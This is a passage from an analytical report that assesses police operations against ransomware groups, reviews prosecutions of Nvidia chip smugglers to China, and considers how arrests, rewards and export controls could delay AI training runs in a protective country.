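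Twelve of the 29 operations came too late to have any measurable effect. In four cases the group had already stopped naming victims, and in eight it had already changed its name. Sanctions came latest, on average 222 days after the group's leak site had become inactive.

In the 17 usable cases, the group continued in eight, stopped in seven and changed its name in two. "Stopped" means the group named no more victims on its leak site.

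| Measure | Usable cases | Continued | Stopped | Changed name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takedown alone | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Takedown and arrests | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Takedown and decryptor | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Takedown, decryptor and arrests | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **All with a takedown** | **8** | **3** | **5** | **0** |
| Arrests | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Decryptor | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Cryptocurrency freeze | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
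| Sanctions | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **All without a takedown** | **9** | **5** | **2** | **2** |

Groups stopped after five of the eight interventions that included a takedown, but after only two of the nine that did not. This is better than the experts interviewed for the study expected. Nine of the 13 police officers, prosecutors and security specialists thought that taking down a leak site was only symbolic. But with so few cases, a gap at least this large would still appear about 15 percent of the time if takedowns made no difference (Fisher's exact test).

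### Which groups really stopped

The paper's list of dates shows that some of the seven stops are doubtful. The five that followed takedowns must be DarkSide, Egregor, NetWalker, Ragnar Locker and Hive. DarkSide is hard to count as a police success, because the researchers could not tell whether police or the group itself took its site down in May 2021, and they list the group as having later become BlackMatter and then ALPHV.

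Egregor appears twice because the researchers counted the arrests of its affiliates and the seizure of its site six days later as separate interventions. The stop they attribute to sanctions does not match any of their dates, because all five sanctions came after the group's last known victim.

Without DarkSide and the sanctions case, and with Egregor counted once, groups stopped in four of 14 cases, or 29 percent instead of 41 percent. The researchers classified all four groups as having faced both a takedown and arrests. LockBit faced both in 2024 but continued, as did the groups that faced only one. Four groups are too few to prove that the combination works, but the pattern fits the view of one police officer interviewed, who thought a combined approach deterred more.

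### What would have happened anyway

The researchers tested the number of stops against a baseline of zero, as if no group would ever disappear without outside pressure. A single stop would have contradicted that assumption, so their significant result (p < 0.001) means little. Many ransomware names are short-lived. The researchers cite Chainalysis estimates that the average name lasted 265 days in 2020, 153 in 2021 and 70 in 2022.

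A rough calculation shows how often a stop might be a coincidence. If names disappear at a constant rate and last 153 days on average, the chance that one disappears in any given week is

1 − e^(−7/153) ≈ 4 percent.

If a ransomware group lasts 70 days on average, the chance that it stops in any given week is about 10 percent. NetWalker, Hive and Ragnar Locker all named their last victims within a week of the police action against them, so coincidence probably doesn't explain all three. Coincidence is even less likely because they were large groups, which tend to last longer than small ones.

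A more serious problem is that a takedown disables the same leak site the researchers use to tell whether a group is active. A group that loses its site and resumes under another name appears to have quit, unless someone notices the connection. A fairer test would match each group the police targeted with groups of similar size and age that they left alone, and compare how many of each disappeared over the next few months. The study doesn't do this. It acknowledges that it cannot establish cause and that its sample is small.

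### Did the groups that continued attack fewer victims?

According to the paper's abstract, groups that continued had fewer victims afterwards. The number fell in six of the nine comparisons and rose in three, but the overall fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.143). The nine comparisons cover only seven groups, because LockBit and Cl0p each appear twice.

The periods before and after are also very different in length. LockBit 3.0 named 1,574 victims before the February 2024 operation and 19 after it, but the data end 14 days after police took over its site. ALPHV named 687 victims before the December 2023 takedown and 64 after it. The group launched around December 2021, according to ITPro's *FBI's landmark takedown of Hive ransomware 'unlikely' to land significant impact*, so it had named about 29 victims a month before the takedown and about 26 a month from then until the data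 ended. On these figures, the takedown hardly slowed the group.

ALPHV shut down soon afterwards, but the study counts it as a group that continued. Information Age's *Stopping ransom gangs* notes that it was unclear whether police had broken the group or its operators had decided to cash in. A longer study might have counted ALPHV as stopped, but without being able to attribute this to the police.

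The only significant change was in the share of victims from technology-intensive industries (p = 0.039), and a second test fell just short of significance (p = 0.064). The researchers describe this as a fall, but in their table the share rises in seven of the nine comparisons, and the average goes from about 20 to about 23 percent. They compared five characteristics, so if the tests were independent, there would be a 23 percent chance of at least one false positive.

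The researchers recommend frequent small interventions over a single large one, and varying the methods so that criminals cannot predict them. Varying the methods is reasonable, but the researchers did not test whether frequent action works better, and the clearest stops in their data followed operations that combined several measures.

### Payments fell while victim counts rose

Ransom payments passed $1 billion in 2023, a record, according to Security Magazine's *Countering ransomware*. Cryptika's *Ransomware Attack 2025 Recap* gives about $1.1 billion for 2023 and $813.6 million for 2024. It describes this as a fall of more than one-third, but its figures give 26 percent. Firms such as Chainalysis estimate these totals by tracing payments to cryptocurrency wallets they have linked to ransomware. Analysts often raise their estimates for earlier years as they identify more wallets, which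 might explain the difference.

The number of known victims has risen. NCC Group counted 7,874 attacks in 2025, 50 percent more than in 2024. Its monthly count rose 23 percent in October 2026, after a record quarter. Check Point's 2026 figures also point to more gangs and fewer paying victims.

These trends are compatible because leak sites mainly name victims who refuse to pay. Suppose there are *N* attacks in a year, a share *s* of victims pay, and the average payment is *m*. Then

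total payments = *N* × *s* × *m*

and, if groups name everyone who refuses,

victims on leak sites = *N* × (1 − *s*).

When more victims refuse to pay, total payments fall and more victims appear on leak sites, even if the number of attacks stays the same. The table illustrates this with invented figures, assuming an average payment of $500,000.

| | Starting year | More victims refuse | More refuse and attacks rise by 25% |
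|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,250 |
| Share who pay | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| Victims on leak sites | 600 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Total payments | $200m | $100m | $125m |

In the last column, leak sites name two-thirds more victims although attacks have risen by only a quarter, and criminals earn much less. NCC Group's 50 percent increase therefore probably overstates the growth in attacks, but refusals to pay are unlikely to explain all of the increase. Refusals can themselves lead to more attacks, since a criminal who wants to keep his income has to find more victims.

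Average payments also vary a lot. Cryptika gives an average of $376,941 for the third quarter of 2025, down 66 percent from the previous quarter, which implies a second-quarter average of about $1.1 million. A few very large payments can produce a swing like that, so one quarter is weak evidence of a trend.

Victim counts are also hard to interpret because they give every leak-site post the same weight as an attack that shuts down a hospital. According to Google Cloud, Cl0p had the third most active leak site in 2025, but the vast majority of its posts involved data theft without ransomware. A group calling itself Babuk 2.0 invented claims and reposted old ones. FunkSec, which had the busiest site between December 2024 and January 2025, often seemed to have done little more than steal data from victims' websites.

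### Where the criminals went

Displacement is the movement of crime to another group, name, place or method after an intervention. Information Age reports that RansomHub, Black Basta and Medusa became busier after police acted against LockBit and ALPHV. *Analysis of Counter-Ransomware Activities in 2024* (BushidoToken, 2025) reports that Western police focused mainly on LockBit that year because it was the biggest and highest-earning operation. This focus probably left its rivals more room to recruit.

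Some of the groups that gained did not last. In its ranking for the second quarter of 2025, the security company Halcyon dropped RansomHub and Black Basta from its top tier, along with LockBit, Cl0p and 8Base, because of police action, internal collapse or affiliates' fading trust. It also added several new names to the ranking.

Conti is the clearest example of a group splitting up. Meurs and colleagues trace at least eight later names to it, including Black Basta, Akira and Royal. The group split after it declared support for Russia's invasion of Ukraine and someone leaked its internal messages, not because of police action. Groups in the study that changed their names after police action usually closed the old site before opening a new one, and did not divide.

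Pressure may still be breaking up the wider criminal market. Recorded Future describes Russian cybercriminals as increasingly mistrustful, and says groups are decentralising to avoid both Western and Russian surveillance. This is a security company's reading of forum posts and chats, but new group names keep appearing, which is consistent with it. A market of small groups is harder for police to disrupt with one operation. It may also be less profitable, because victims have less reason to trust a group with no record of keeping its promises.

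Some criminals have changed their methods instead. Broadcom (2026) describes Scattered LAPSUS$ Hunters, which is believed to be a collaboration between three groups and sells extortion as a service without necessarily locking any files. Giving Hive's victims decryption keys was one of the most useful things the FBI did for them, but keys don't help victims when criminals have only copied their data.

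An operation that only displaces criminals can still set them back. Meurs and colleagues cite a study of 220 sellers who moved to a new darknet market after police closed their old one. Most started again under new identities and lost their reputations. Ransomware affiliates face a similar loss if they cannot take their track record to a new operator.

### Four ways to judge an operation

Smeets, MacColl and colleagues, in *Assessing the Impact of Ransomware Interventions and Countermeasures*, propose judging operations on four dimensions:

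- severity, or how badly the operation hurts its target;
- scope, or how much of the criminal market it reaches;
- longevity and reversibility, or how long the damage lasts and how easily the criminals can undo it;
- signalling value, or what other criminals, victims and governments learn from it.

They also distinguish effects on one group from effects on ransomware as a whole, and warn against treating publicity as impact. Their four cases are REvil, Emotet, Hive and LockBit. The grades in the table are a separate attempt to apply their framework to the public evidence, and Smeets and colleagues might grade the cases differently.

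| Case | Severity | Scope | Longevity and reversibility | Signalling value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REvil | High: five known victims after a free decryptor appeared, 312 before | Mostly one group | Brand ended, but some members probably moved on | Mixed: Russia arrested members but tried them for card fraud |
| Emotet | High: police took control of the whole botnet | Broad: several groups could use it to get into networks | Returned in about a year | Low: police were still looking for its leader years later |
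| Hive | High: victims received keys for months | One group and its affiliates | Name never returned, but another group acquired the code | High among affiliates |
| LockBit | Moderate at first, higher over time | Largest group at the time | Sites returned within five days, reputation did not recover | Very high |

The effect of the operations on REvil is hard to judge because so much happened at once. A decryptor appeared in September 2021, and the group named its last victim a month later, five days before American authorities took down its site. Arrests and sanctions followed. If the group had already stopped, the takedown was not the cause, but American officials had reportedly hacked its servers earlier that year, and the group may have known.

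Emotet had the broadest reach because it supplied access to other criminals. Symantec's *Ransomware 2025* (2025) says that botnets such as Emotet, Trickbot and Qakbot were for years the main way ransomware entered networks, and that attackers adapted quickly when conditions changed. Disrupting a shared supplier can slow many groups at once, but also gives them all a reason to look for others.

The Hive and LockBit operations show a trade-off between helping victims and frightening criminals. The FBI kept its access to Hive secret, which helped victims but meant the operation could not deter anyone until it ended. Criminals then reacted quickly. Intel 471's *How Offensive Action is Countering Ransomware* reports that several people associated with Hive deactivated their profiles on three criminal forums the day after the announcement. The FBI had also seized information on 250 affiliates.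 The police who took over LockBit's site publicised their access at once, which damaged the group's reputation more but probably helped fewer victims.

The later use of Hive's code makes it less certain how long the group lasted. Nine months after the takedown, a group called Hunters International was using Hive's software. Hive's operators said they had sold it and that the two groups were separate, and Meurs and colleagues accepted this. But operators who had stayed on would have good reason to say the same thing to avoid the police.

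Signalling is the hardest dimension to measure because police cannot easily see what criminals believe. RUSI describes a method called MARBLE, which borrows from marketing and looks for damage to a group's brand among its members, customers and victims. This is more practical than trying to measure fear in general. Evidence would include forum bans, complaints from affiliates and victims' refusals to pay. But a ruined brand may matter less if criminals can easily create a new one. The framework's distinction between one group and the whole market is useful because all four operations look more successful against their targets than against ransomware overall.

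### How much did police contribute?

The strongest evidence that police reduced ransomware income is that payments fell in 2024, after operations against ALPHV in December 2023 and LockBit in February 2024. Computer Weekly credited the LockBit operation with a lasting impact on the ransomware economy. The consultancy S-RM (2025) said more cautiously that such operations "may be squeezing ransomware revenues".

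Police operations could have caused a substantial part of the $286 million fall in ransomware payments in 2024. LockBit took at least $500 million over roughly four years and ALPHV nearly $300 million over about two, or about $275 million a year between them on average. But the operations could explain the whole fall only if they had ended both groups' income and no other group had gained from it. ALPHV may have received $22 million from Change Healthcare that year, LockBit was still collecting ransoms, and some of their affiliates went to work for rivals. Other causes must therefore have contributed, unless the two groups had been earning much more in 2023 than their average.

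Better defences, including backups, are one likely cause of the fall in payments. Cryptika attributes the fall partly to companies detecting attacks sooner, and partly to victims realising that paying often fails to recover their files or prevent leaks. These changes would have reduced payments even if police had done nothing.

Police work and victims' refusals to pay are hard to separate, though. The LockBit operation revealed that the group had kept data it promised to delete, which gave other companies a new reason to refuse. Sanctions also made some payments illegal. The police therefore deserve some credit for the refusals, but not for the whole fall.

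Fear among affiliates may also have contributed. *After Success Against Ransomware's Big Two, Can Police Repeat the Trick?* describes findings from Coveware, a company that helps victims respond to attacks. Coveware found that in early 2024 affiliates wondered whether police could identify them through their links to the compromised groups, and whether it was too risky to continue. If some did leave, others probably replaced them or those who stayed worked harder, because the number of victims rose in 2025.

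There is no control group for ransomware as a whole, because nobody can observe a 2024 without Operation Cronos. Police operations, new defences and changes in victims' attitudes also affected the same criminals at about the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. Duo's *Challenges Remain in Evaluating Ransomware Crackdowns* adds that data are limited, partly because many victims do not have to report attacks or payments.

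With more complete reporting, researchers could run a better test by comparing how often victims paid LockBit before and after February 2024 with how often similar victims paid groups that police had not targeted. If payment rates fell equally for all groups, backups and general attitudes would be the more likely explanation, though news of the operation could also have discouraged victims of other groups from paying. If rates fell much more for LockBit, the operation would explain more of the drop.

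## Charges, arrests and rewards already used over AI chips and companies

There is no public record of a prosecutor in any country charging someone with training an AI model as such, and few laws would allow it. Under the European Union's AI Act, officials can fine companies that train very large models without meeting certain duties, but breaking those rules is not a crime. Governments have instead charged and arrested people who supply the AI industry, mainly chip smugglers.

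Most of these cases rest on American export controls. Since 2022 the US Commerce Department has restricted sales of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China, and anyone who conspires to export them without a licence faces up to 20 years in prison.

### Smuggling cases in the United States

In December 2025 the Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation of people who bought Nvidia chips in the United States and sent them to China. Alan Hao Hsu of Missouri City, Texas, and his company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty two months earlier. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Hsu and his company received more than $50 million from China to help pay for the chips.

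Agents arrested two other men, both in the United States. Fanyue Gong, a Chinese citizen living in Brooklyn, allegedly had workers in American warehouses replace Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company, "Sandkyan". Benlin Yuan, a Canadian who ran the American subsidiary of a large Beijing technology company, allegedly agreed to tell the people inspecting the relabelled chips not to say the chips were going to China. Prosecutors say both men conspired with employees of a Hong Kong logistics company and a Chinese AI company, but they named neither company and announced no charges against those employees.

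That same month President Donald Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Exporting them without a licence remained a crime, but other governments may find it harder to treat the offence as serious when Washington is willing to license the same sale.

The largest case followed in March 2026, when prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, co-founder of an American server manufacturer; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker. Prosecutors did not name the manufacturer, but The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* identifies it as Super Micro Computer. The company is not a defendant.

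A company in Southeast Asia allegedly bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, claiming to be the final user. A shipping firm then repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China, including at least $510 million worth in about three weeks in spring 2025, according to the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. The defendants allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of dummy servers to fool auditors. Cameras recorded two brokers, one of them named Sun, using a hair dryer to move serial number stickers onto the dummies.

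Agents arrested Liaw and Sun in California. Sun has since pleaded guilty, and Liaw has pleaded not guilty. Chang, a Taiwanese citizen, has still not appeared, according to UA.News' *In the US, Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*.

In October 2026 agents arrested Greg Lui, who owned a computer company near Los Angeles, for allegedly smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers. The Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) quotes an FBI official who alleges that Lui sold them to the Chinese government. Prosecutors say he told manufacturers that the customers were in Malaysia and Singapore. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026), one order, worth about $7.6 million, was for 27 servers with H100 chips, and an accomplice emailed a Malaysian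 official that all 27 had gone on to China.

At that order's price of about $281,000 a server, $300 million would buy roughly 1,100 servers, or some 8,500 chips if each server held the usual eight. Some of Lui's servers contained the older and cheaper A100, so the true number could be quite different. For comparison, the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 Nvidia chips of a type weakened for the Chinese market. A single smuggling ring could supply enough chips for a serious training run, though nobody has shown publicly what Lui's customers did with theirs.

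Smaller cases involved similar routes. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) describes a Tampa company, Janford Realtor, that sent 400 A100 chips through Malaysia and Thailand before agents stopped a shipment of 50 H200s. The Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* reports that prosecutors also charged a Chinese citizen, Stanley Yi Zheng, and two Americans with seeking millions of dollars' worth of chips to send to China through Thailand.

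| Case | Alleged goods or payments | Accused in the United States | Known fugitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janford Realtor, November 2025 | 400 A100 chips sent, 50 H200s stopped; $3.89m in payments | Four people charged | None |
| Gatekeeper, December 2025 | At least $160m of H100 and H200 chips | Hsu pleaded guilty; Gong and Yuan arrested | None |
| Server manufacturer, March 2026 | $2.5bn of servers bought, at least $510m of them diverted | Liaw and Sun arrested | Chang |
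| Lui, October 2026 | Over $300m of servers | Lui arrested | None |

Prosecutors charged eleven people in these four cases, and only Chang is known to be at large. By comparison, four of the seven alleged LockBit members charged in New Jersey were out of reach in Russia. The difference is probably that ransomware groups don't need members in the United States, while smugglers of American chips usually need someone who can place orders with American suppliers, and that person often lives there.

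None of these cases reached the Chinese organisations that were allegedly going to use the chips. Yuan's case came closest, because his employer belonged to a Beijing company, but prosecutors accuse him of helping a logistics firm and do not say his own company was the buyer. The charges can make chips slower and more expensive to obtain, but a Chinese developer who loses one intermediary can look for another.

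### Singapore and Taiwan use their own laws

Many smuggled chips pass through countries where American export controls are not law. Singapore's government expects companies to take other countries' controls into account but does not enforce them. Its police instead investigate lies told in Singapore. Between February 2025 and July 2026, prosecutors there charged four people and four companies with offences that include fraud over server purchases, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). One defendant, Li Ming, who is on bail, allegedly told an American supplier that servers were for his Singapore company when they were going to Malaysia and then somewhere else.

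Singapore's police also held the passport of Alice Huang, the former head of the Singapore cloud-computing company Megaspeed, for eight months. On 24 June 2025 American export officials inspected Megaspeed's servers with Huang, then its chief executive, present. The police interviewed her that day and took her passport because she lived abroad and might not have returned. In February 2026 they concluded that there was too little evidence to charge her over false declarations. They warned her for giving them inaccurate information about her role, returned her passport and barred her from re-entering Singapore. She left the same day.

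After the inspection, the US Justice Department took the lead in a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, according to *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (The Straits Times, 2026). American officials have announced no charges against Huang, and Megaspeed says its business was lawful. It is unclear whether prosecutors lacked evidence or doubted that Singapore would extradite her. An export charge alone might have failed the dual criminality test.

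The two governments also give different impressions of how well they cooperated. American officials say their investigation began in 2024, while Singapore says it first learned of their interest on the day of the inspection. Singapore's police asked the Justice Department and the FBI several times for help getting records from Supermicro, but say they received little. Six other people remain under investigation. None has been in Singapore since February 2025, when prosecutors brought the first public charges, so they may have decided it was no longer safe to visit.

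Taiwan has prosecuted people on the selling side. In August 2026 prosecutors indicted nine people, including an Nvidia manager whom they called the core figure in a network that smuggled 74 servers to China. The coast guard had seized another 56 servers in May, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Sought Taipei's Help Over Employee's Chip Smuggling Case*. Nvidia says it found no sign that its employee knew of the scheme. Most of the defendants are charged with forgery and breach of trust because breaking American export law is not a crime in Taiwan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan indicts 10 for smuggling US military-grade chips to China*.

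If Steven Chang, the fugitive in the Supermicro case, is in Taiwan, the United States has no extradition treaty under which to request him, and the main American charge against him has no exact Taiwanese equivalent. Taiwan's prosecutors do pursue similar cases themselves, so it is not a haven in the way Russia is. Taiwan also plans to align its chip controls with the American ones, which would make foreign requests easier to grant.

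### Meng Wanzhou and the two Canadians

The best-known arrest of a Chinese technology executive was unrelated to AI. Meng Wanzhou was chief financial officer of Huawei, a Chinese telecoms company, and the daughter of its founder. A New York court issued a secret warrant for her in August 2018. On 1 December, Canadian officers arrested her at the request of the United States when she landed in Vancouver to change planes on her way from Hong Kong to Mexico.

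American prosecutors alleged that at a meeting in 2013 Meng misled the bank HSBC about Huawei's control of Skycom, a company doing business in Iran, and so exposed the bank to penalties for breaking American sanctions. Meng denied wrongdoing. A Canadian judge released her on bail of C$10 million, and she spent the next few years in one of her Vancouver homes wearing an ankle monitor.

Her lawyers argued that the case failed the dual criminality test. They said Canada no longer had comparable sanctions on Iran, so a bank there would have risked no penalty for handling the payments, and without a risk of loss there could be no fraud. Prosecutors replied that the crime was lying to a bank, which Canada also punishes.

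In May 2020 Heather Holmes, a senior judge in British Columbia, ruled for the prosecutors. She found that the alleged conduct was essentially fraud, so Canadian law did not need to contain the same sanctions as American law. She could consider the American sanctions as background explaining why a false statement put HSBC at risk. The ruling did not settle whether Meng should be extradited, and her lawyers went on to argue that officials had violated her rights and that the case was political.

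Prosecutors may also be able to charge chip smugglers for lying to manufacturers about who would use the chips, as prosecutors in Singapore have done. This would not work against a developer who bought chips legally and trained a model openly, because the developer would not have lied.

China retaliated against Canada by detaining two Canadians on 10 December 2018, nine days after Meng's arrest. They were Michael Kovrig, a former diplomat who worked for a research group, and Michael Spavor, who organised trips to North Korea. Chinese courts tried both men on spying charges and sentenced Spavor to 11 years in prison in August 2021, but announced no verdict for Kovrig. Chinese officials denied taking hostages, but in 2020 a foreign ministry spokesman suggested that ending Meng's case could help resolve theirs.

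On 24 September 2021 Meng reached a deferred prosecution agreement with American prosecutors, who promised to drop the charges if she kept to its terms. She accepted a statement of facts, including that she had made untrue statements to HSBC, but did not plead guilty. The United States withdrew its extradition request and she flew home. China released Kovrig and Spavor the same day. An American judge dismissed Meng's case in December 2022.

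American prosecutors had a valid warrant, a cooperative country and a favourable ruling on dual criminality, yet after almost three years they had no trial. Canada suffered most of the consequences of an American case. When France later exchanged the basketball player Daniil Kasatkin, a foreign government was also holding a French citizen. Any state asked to arrest a prominent AI developer would have to consider the risk to its own citizens in the developer's country.

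### China keeps its AI experts at home

Chinese officials seem to have learned from Meng's arrest. In late February 2025 *The Wall Street Journal*, relying on unnamed sources, reported that they had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials reportedly feared that travellers might reveal details of China's progress, or that the United States might have an executive arrested and use him as a bargaining chip. Those who did travel had to report their plans beforehand and brief officials when they returned. The newspaper described this as guidance, not a formal ban.

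DeepSeek's restrictions were tighter, by one account. *The Information*, an American technology publication, reported in March 2025 that some DeepSeek staff could not travel abroad freely and that the company's parent was holding certain employees' passports.

Chinese law also lets the authorities forbid citizens to leave the country if they decide that the departure might harm national security. In March 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that China had stopped two founders of Manus, an AI start-up, from leaving while officials reviewed its sale to Meta. Nobody abroad was trying to arrest the founders. The officials apparently wanted to keep control of the company's people and technology.

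A state can therefore stop its own experts from travelling abroad, both to protect them and to avoid losing them. Either way, foreign police cannot arrest them abroad. Several wanted hackers in Russia have decided that a holiday was worth the risk, but an AI researcher without a passport cannot make that choice. He also cannot easily defect, or meet foreign investigators somewhere safe to sell them information.

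Restricting researchers' travel also harms the state that does it. Researchers miss conferences and lose foreign colleagues and some business, and talented students abroad may be reluctant to return to jobs that could take away their freedom to travel. It is hard to tell how large this harm is, because there is no good public evidence of how many people the Chinese restrictions cover.

### Paying people who report smuggling

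The State Department's reward programmes cover hackers, but the Commerce Department has no comparable programme for people who report illegal chip exports. US Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner proposed one in April 2025 in the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act. Informants whose information led to a fine of more than $1 million would receive 10 to 30 percent of it. The bill would also protect informants from retaliation by their employers.

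On those terms, a tip that led to a $100 million fine would earn at least $10 million, the State Department's usual maximum reward for a ransomware leader. The informant would be legally entitled to a minimum share, whereas State Department rewards are discretionary.

The size of the reward would depend on whether the defendant could pay. A federal prosecutor described Hao Global as a shell company with virtually no assets, according to Dennis, so a tip about a company like that might earn little. A tip about a large manufacturer that ignored warning signs could earn much more. The programme would therefore give employees of legitimate firms more reason to come forward than members of smuggling rings.

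Smuggling still involves many people who could become informants. In the cases above, warehouse workers changed labels, shipping firms repacked servers and hired inspectors were allegedly told what not to mention. Many of these people were paid little compared with the value of the chips, and some were in the United States, where police could protect them.

Congress has shown more interest in other chip bills. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included three of them in November 2026, but not the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act. Lawmakers were pressing for the three after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted to an affair with Megaspeed's former head, whom some American officials suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. Beijing denies the ties.

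### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese developer does not need to smuggle chips if it can rent them in another country. It can send its data to a data centre there, train the model remotely and copy the weights home. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia, where their company had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips. They carried the training data in suitcases full of hard drives because sending it over the internet would have taken too long.

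Megaspeed did this kind of business on a larger scale. It told Nvidia that the Chinese technology company Alibaba was a main customer, joined Nvidia's partner programme in November 2023 and brought servers to Malaysia. ETV Bharat's *Chinese National Charged In Singapore Played Key Role In Megaspeed* (2026), which relays the *Journal*'s reporting, says Megaspeed legally supplied computing power to Alibaba. The same reporting alleges that Megaspeed sent some of the servers to a company in Shanghai, which would have broken American export law.

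A rented data centre is the closest equivalent in AI to a criminal's server abroad. The machines are outside the haven, in a country whose police can enter the building, and the owner's records may show who used them. But the Dutch police who raided bulletproof hosts were investigating crimes under Dutch law. Malaysian police would need an offence under Malaysian law to investigate, and renting chips to a Chinese company is generally not one.

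By June 2026 the Commerce Department had clarified that exporters need a licence to sell advanced chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in third countries, according to *Senators Urge Tightening of Rules on Chip Contract Manufacturers* (2026). The clarification did not stop an independent local firm from buying the chips and renting them to a Chinese customer, and some experts worried that front companies could evade the rule.

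On 17 November 2026 the department went further and said it would limit exports of advanced chips to parts of Southeast Asia, including Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that Chinese companies have used these countries to get computing power for training. Export limits would not by themselves remove the chips already there.

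Renting chips remotely is still mostly outside American control. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would let the Commerce Department regulate remote use of chips as it regulates exports. The White House has also added provisions on overseas data centres to the AI Overwatch Act, one of the three bills in the defence package. Another, the Chip Security Act, would make chipmakers track the location of their processors and report suspected diversion. Nvidia has said it will require certain foreign cloud companies to use its own tracking technology. Industry executives object that compulsory tracking would discourage foreign buyers and help Chinese competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*. Tracking would help catch a server that moved from Malaysia to Shanghai, but it would not detect a Chinese customer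 using the server remotely while it stayed in Malaysia.

One existing American rule applies to some AI training. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that companies may need a licence to provide chips, or access to them, if they know that a customer in China will use them to train a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A cloud company that knowingly provided access for such a purpose without a licence could be prosecuted. The rule does not cover a Chinese company that rents chips to train an ordinary commercial model, however capable the model turns out to be.

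## How each tool would work against AI training in a protected country

No government has yet tried to stop a training run in a haven, so the judgements here about how a developer or its protectors would react are inferred mostly from past cases against hackers. Much depends on who is protecting the developer.

Officials in a weak state might let a developer build a data centre and protect it in return for fees or bribes, but the country would make none of the chips and supply few of the engineers. Foreign governments could outbid the developer or threaten the officials' money abroad. Russian hackers thought the Maldives was safe until its government secretly agreed to hand Roman Seleznev over to the Americans.

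A stronger state might tolerate a private developer without directing it, roughly as Russia treats ransomware groups, though Russia's protection has proved conditional. Officials can plausibly deny knowing about a few hackers with laptops, but not about a data center that uses as much electricity as a town. A government that has connected the data center to its grid would probably also want a say in what the model is for, so it could go from tolerating the developer to sponsoring it.

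A major power could fund the whole project, keep the staff inside its borders and retaliate against any country that arrested them. China is the usual example, but the United States could also be the protector. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, covers five of the world's top developers, all owned by American companies. If other countries banned large training runs and the United States did not, it would be a safe haven for those five.

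### What a developer needs from abroad

| | Ransomware group | Training project |
|---|---|---|
| Victims | Almost all abroad | None needed |
| Income | Ransoms from abroad, in cryptocurrency | Investors, customers or a government, possibly all at home |
| Computers | A few rented servers, often abroad | Many thousands of chips, mostly imported, then kept in one place |
| Reputation | Victims and affiliates must trust the group | Staff and funders must trust the company |
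| Staff | Operators at home, affiliates in many countries | Hundreds of specialists, mostly employees |
| Supplies once running | New servers and new ways into victims' networks | Electricity, spare parts and salaries |

A ransomware group has to keep dealing with foreigners because its money comes from them, and police can interfere with each attack, payment and leak-site posting. A training project deals with foreigners mainly while it is buying chips and hiring. Once the chips are running inside the haven, the project can finish a model without any transactions abroad.

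Buying chips for AI training is much easier to interfere with than anything a ransomware group does. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, put the price of 16 Nvidia H100 chips at about $500,000. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the race to build more powerful AI. At that price, 100,000 chips cost about $3.1 billion, almost four times what all ransomware groups together are thought to have collected in 2024. Few companies can make such chips. According to the paper, the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print them.

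Smugglers can still get chips through. A September 2026 item in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Because servers contain other parts, that sum would buy somewhat fewer than 100,000 H100s, which is still enough for a large training run.

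People are the other scarce supply. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff between them, and that the people critical to the most advanced models probably number in the hundreds. The head of an Amazon research lab said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge training budget. Police could list a group that small, whereas they could not identify every ransomware affiliate.

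### How much delay a disruption buys

The length of a training run is

days = operations ÷ (chips × speed × utilisation × 86,400).

Operations is the number of calculations the run needs. Speed is each chip's peak number of calculations per second, utilisation is the share of that peak the chip achieves in practice, and 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day.

The largest training run known to Epoch AI produced Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, and took about 5×10²⁶ operations. Suppose a developer repeats it on 100,000 chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second, about that of an H100, at 35 percent utilisation:

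5×10²⁶ ÷ (10⁵ × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 86,400) ≈ 165 days.

If police or customs officers keep a fifth of the chips from ever arriving, the same run takes 207 days, or about 41 more.

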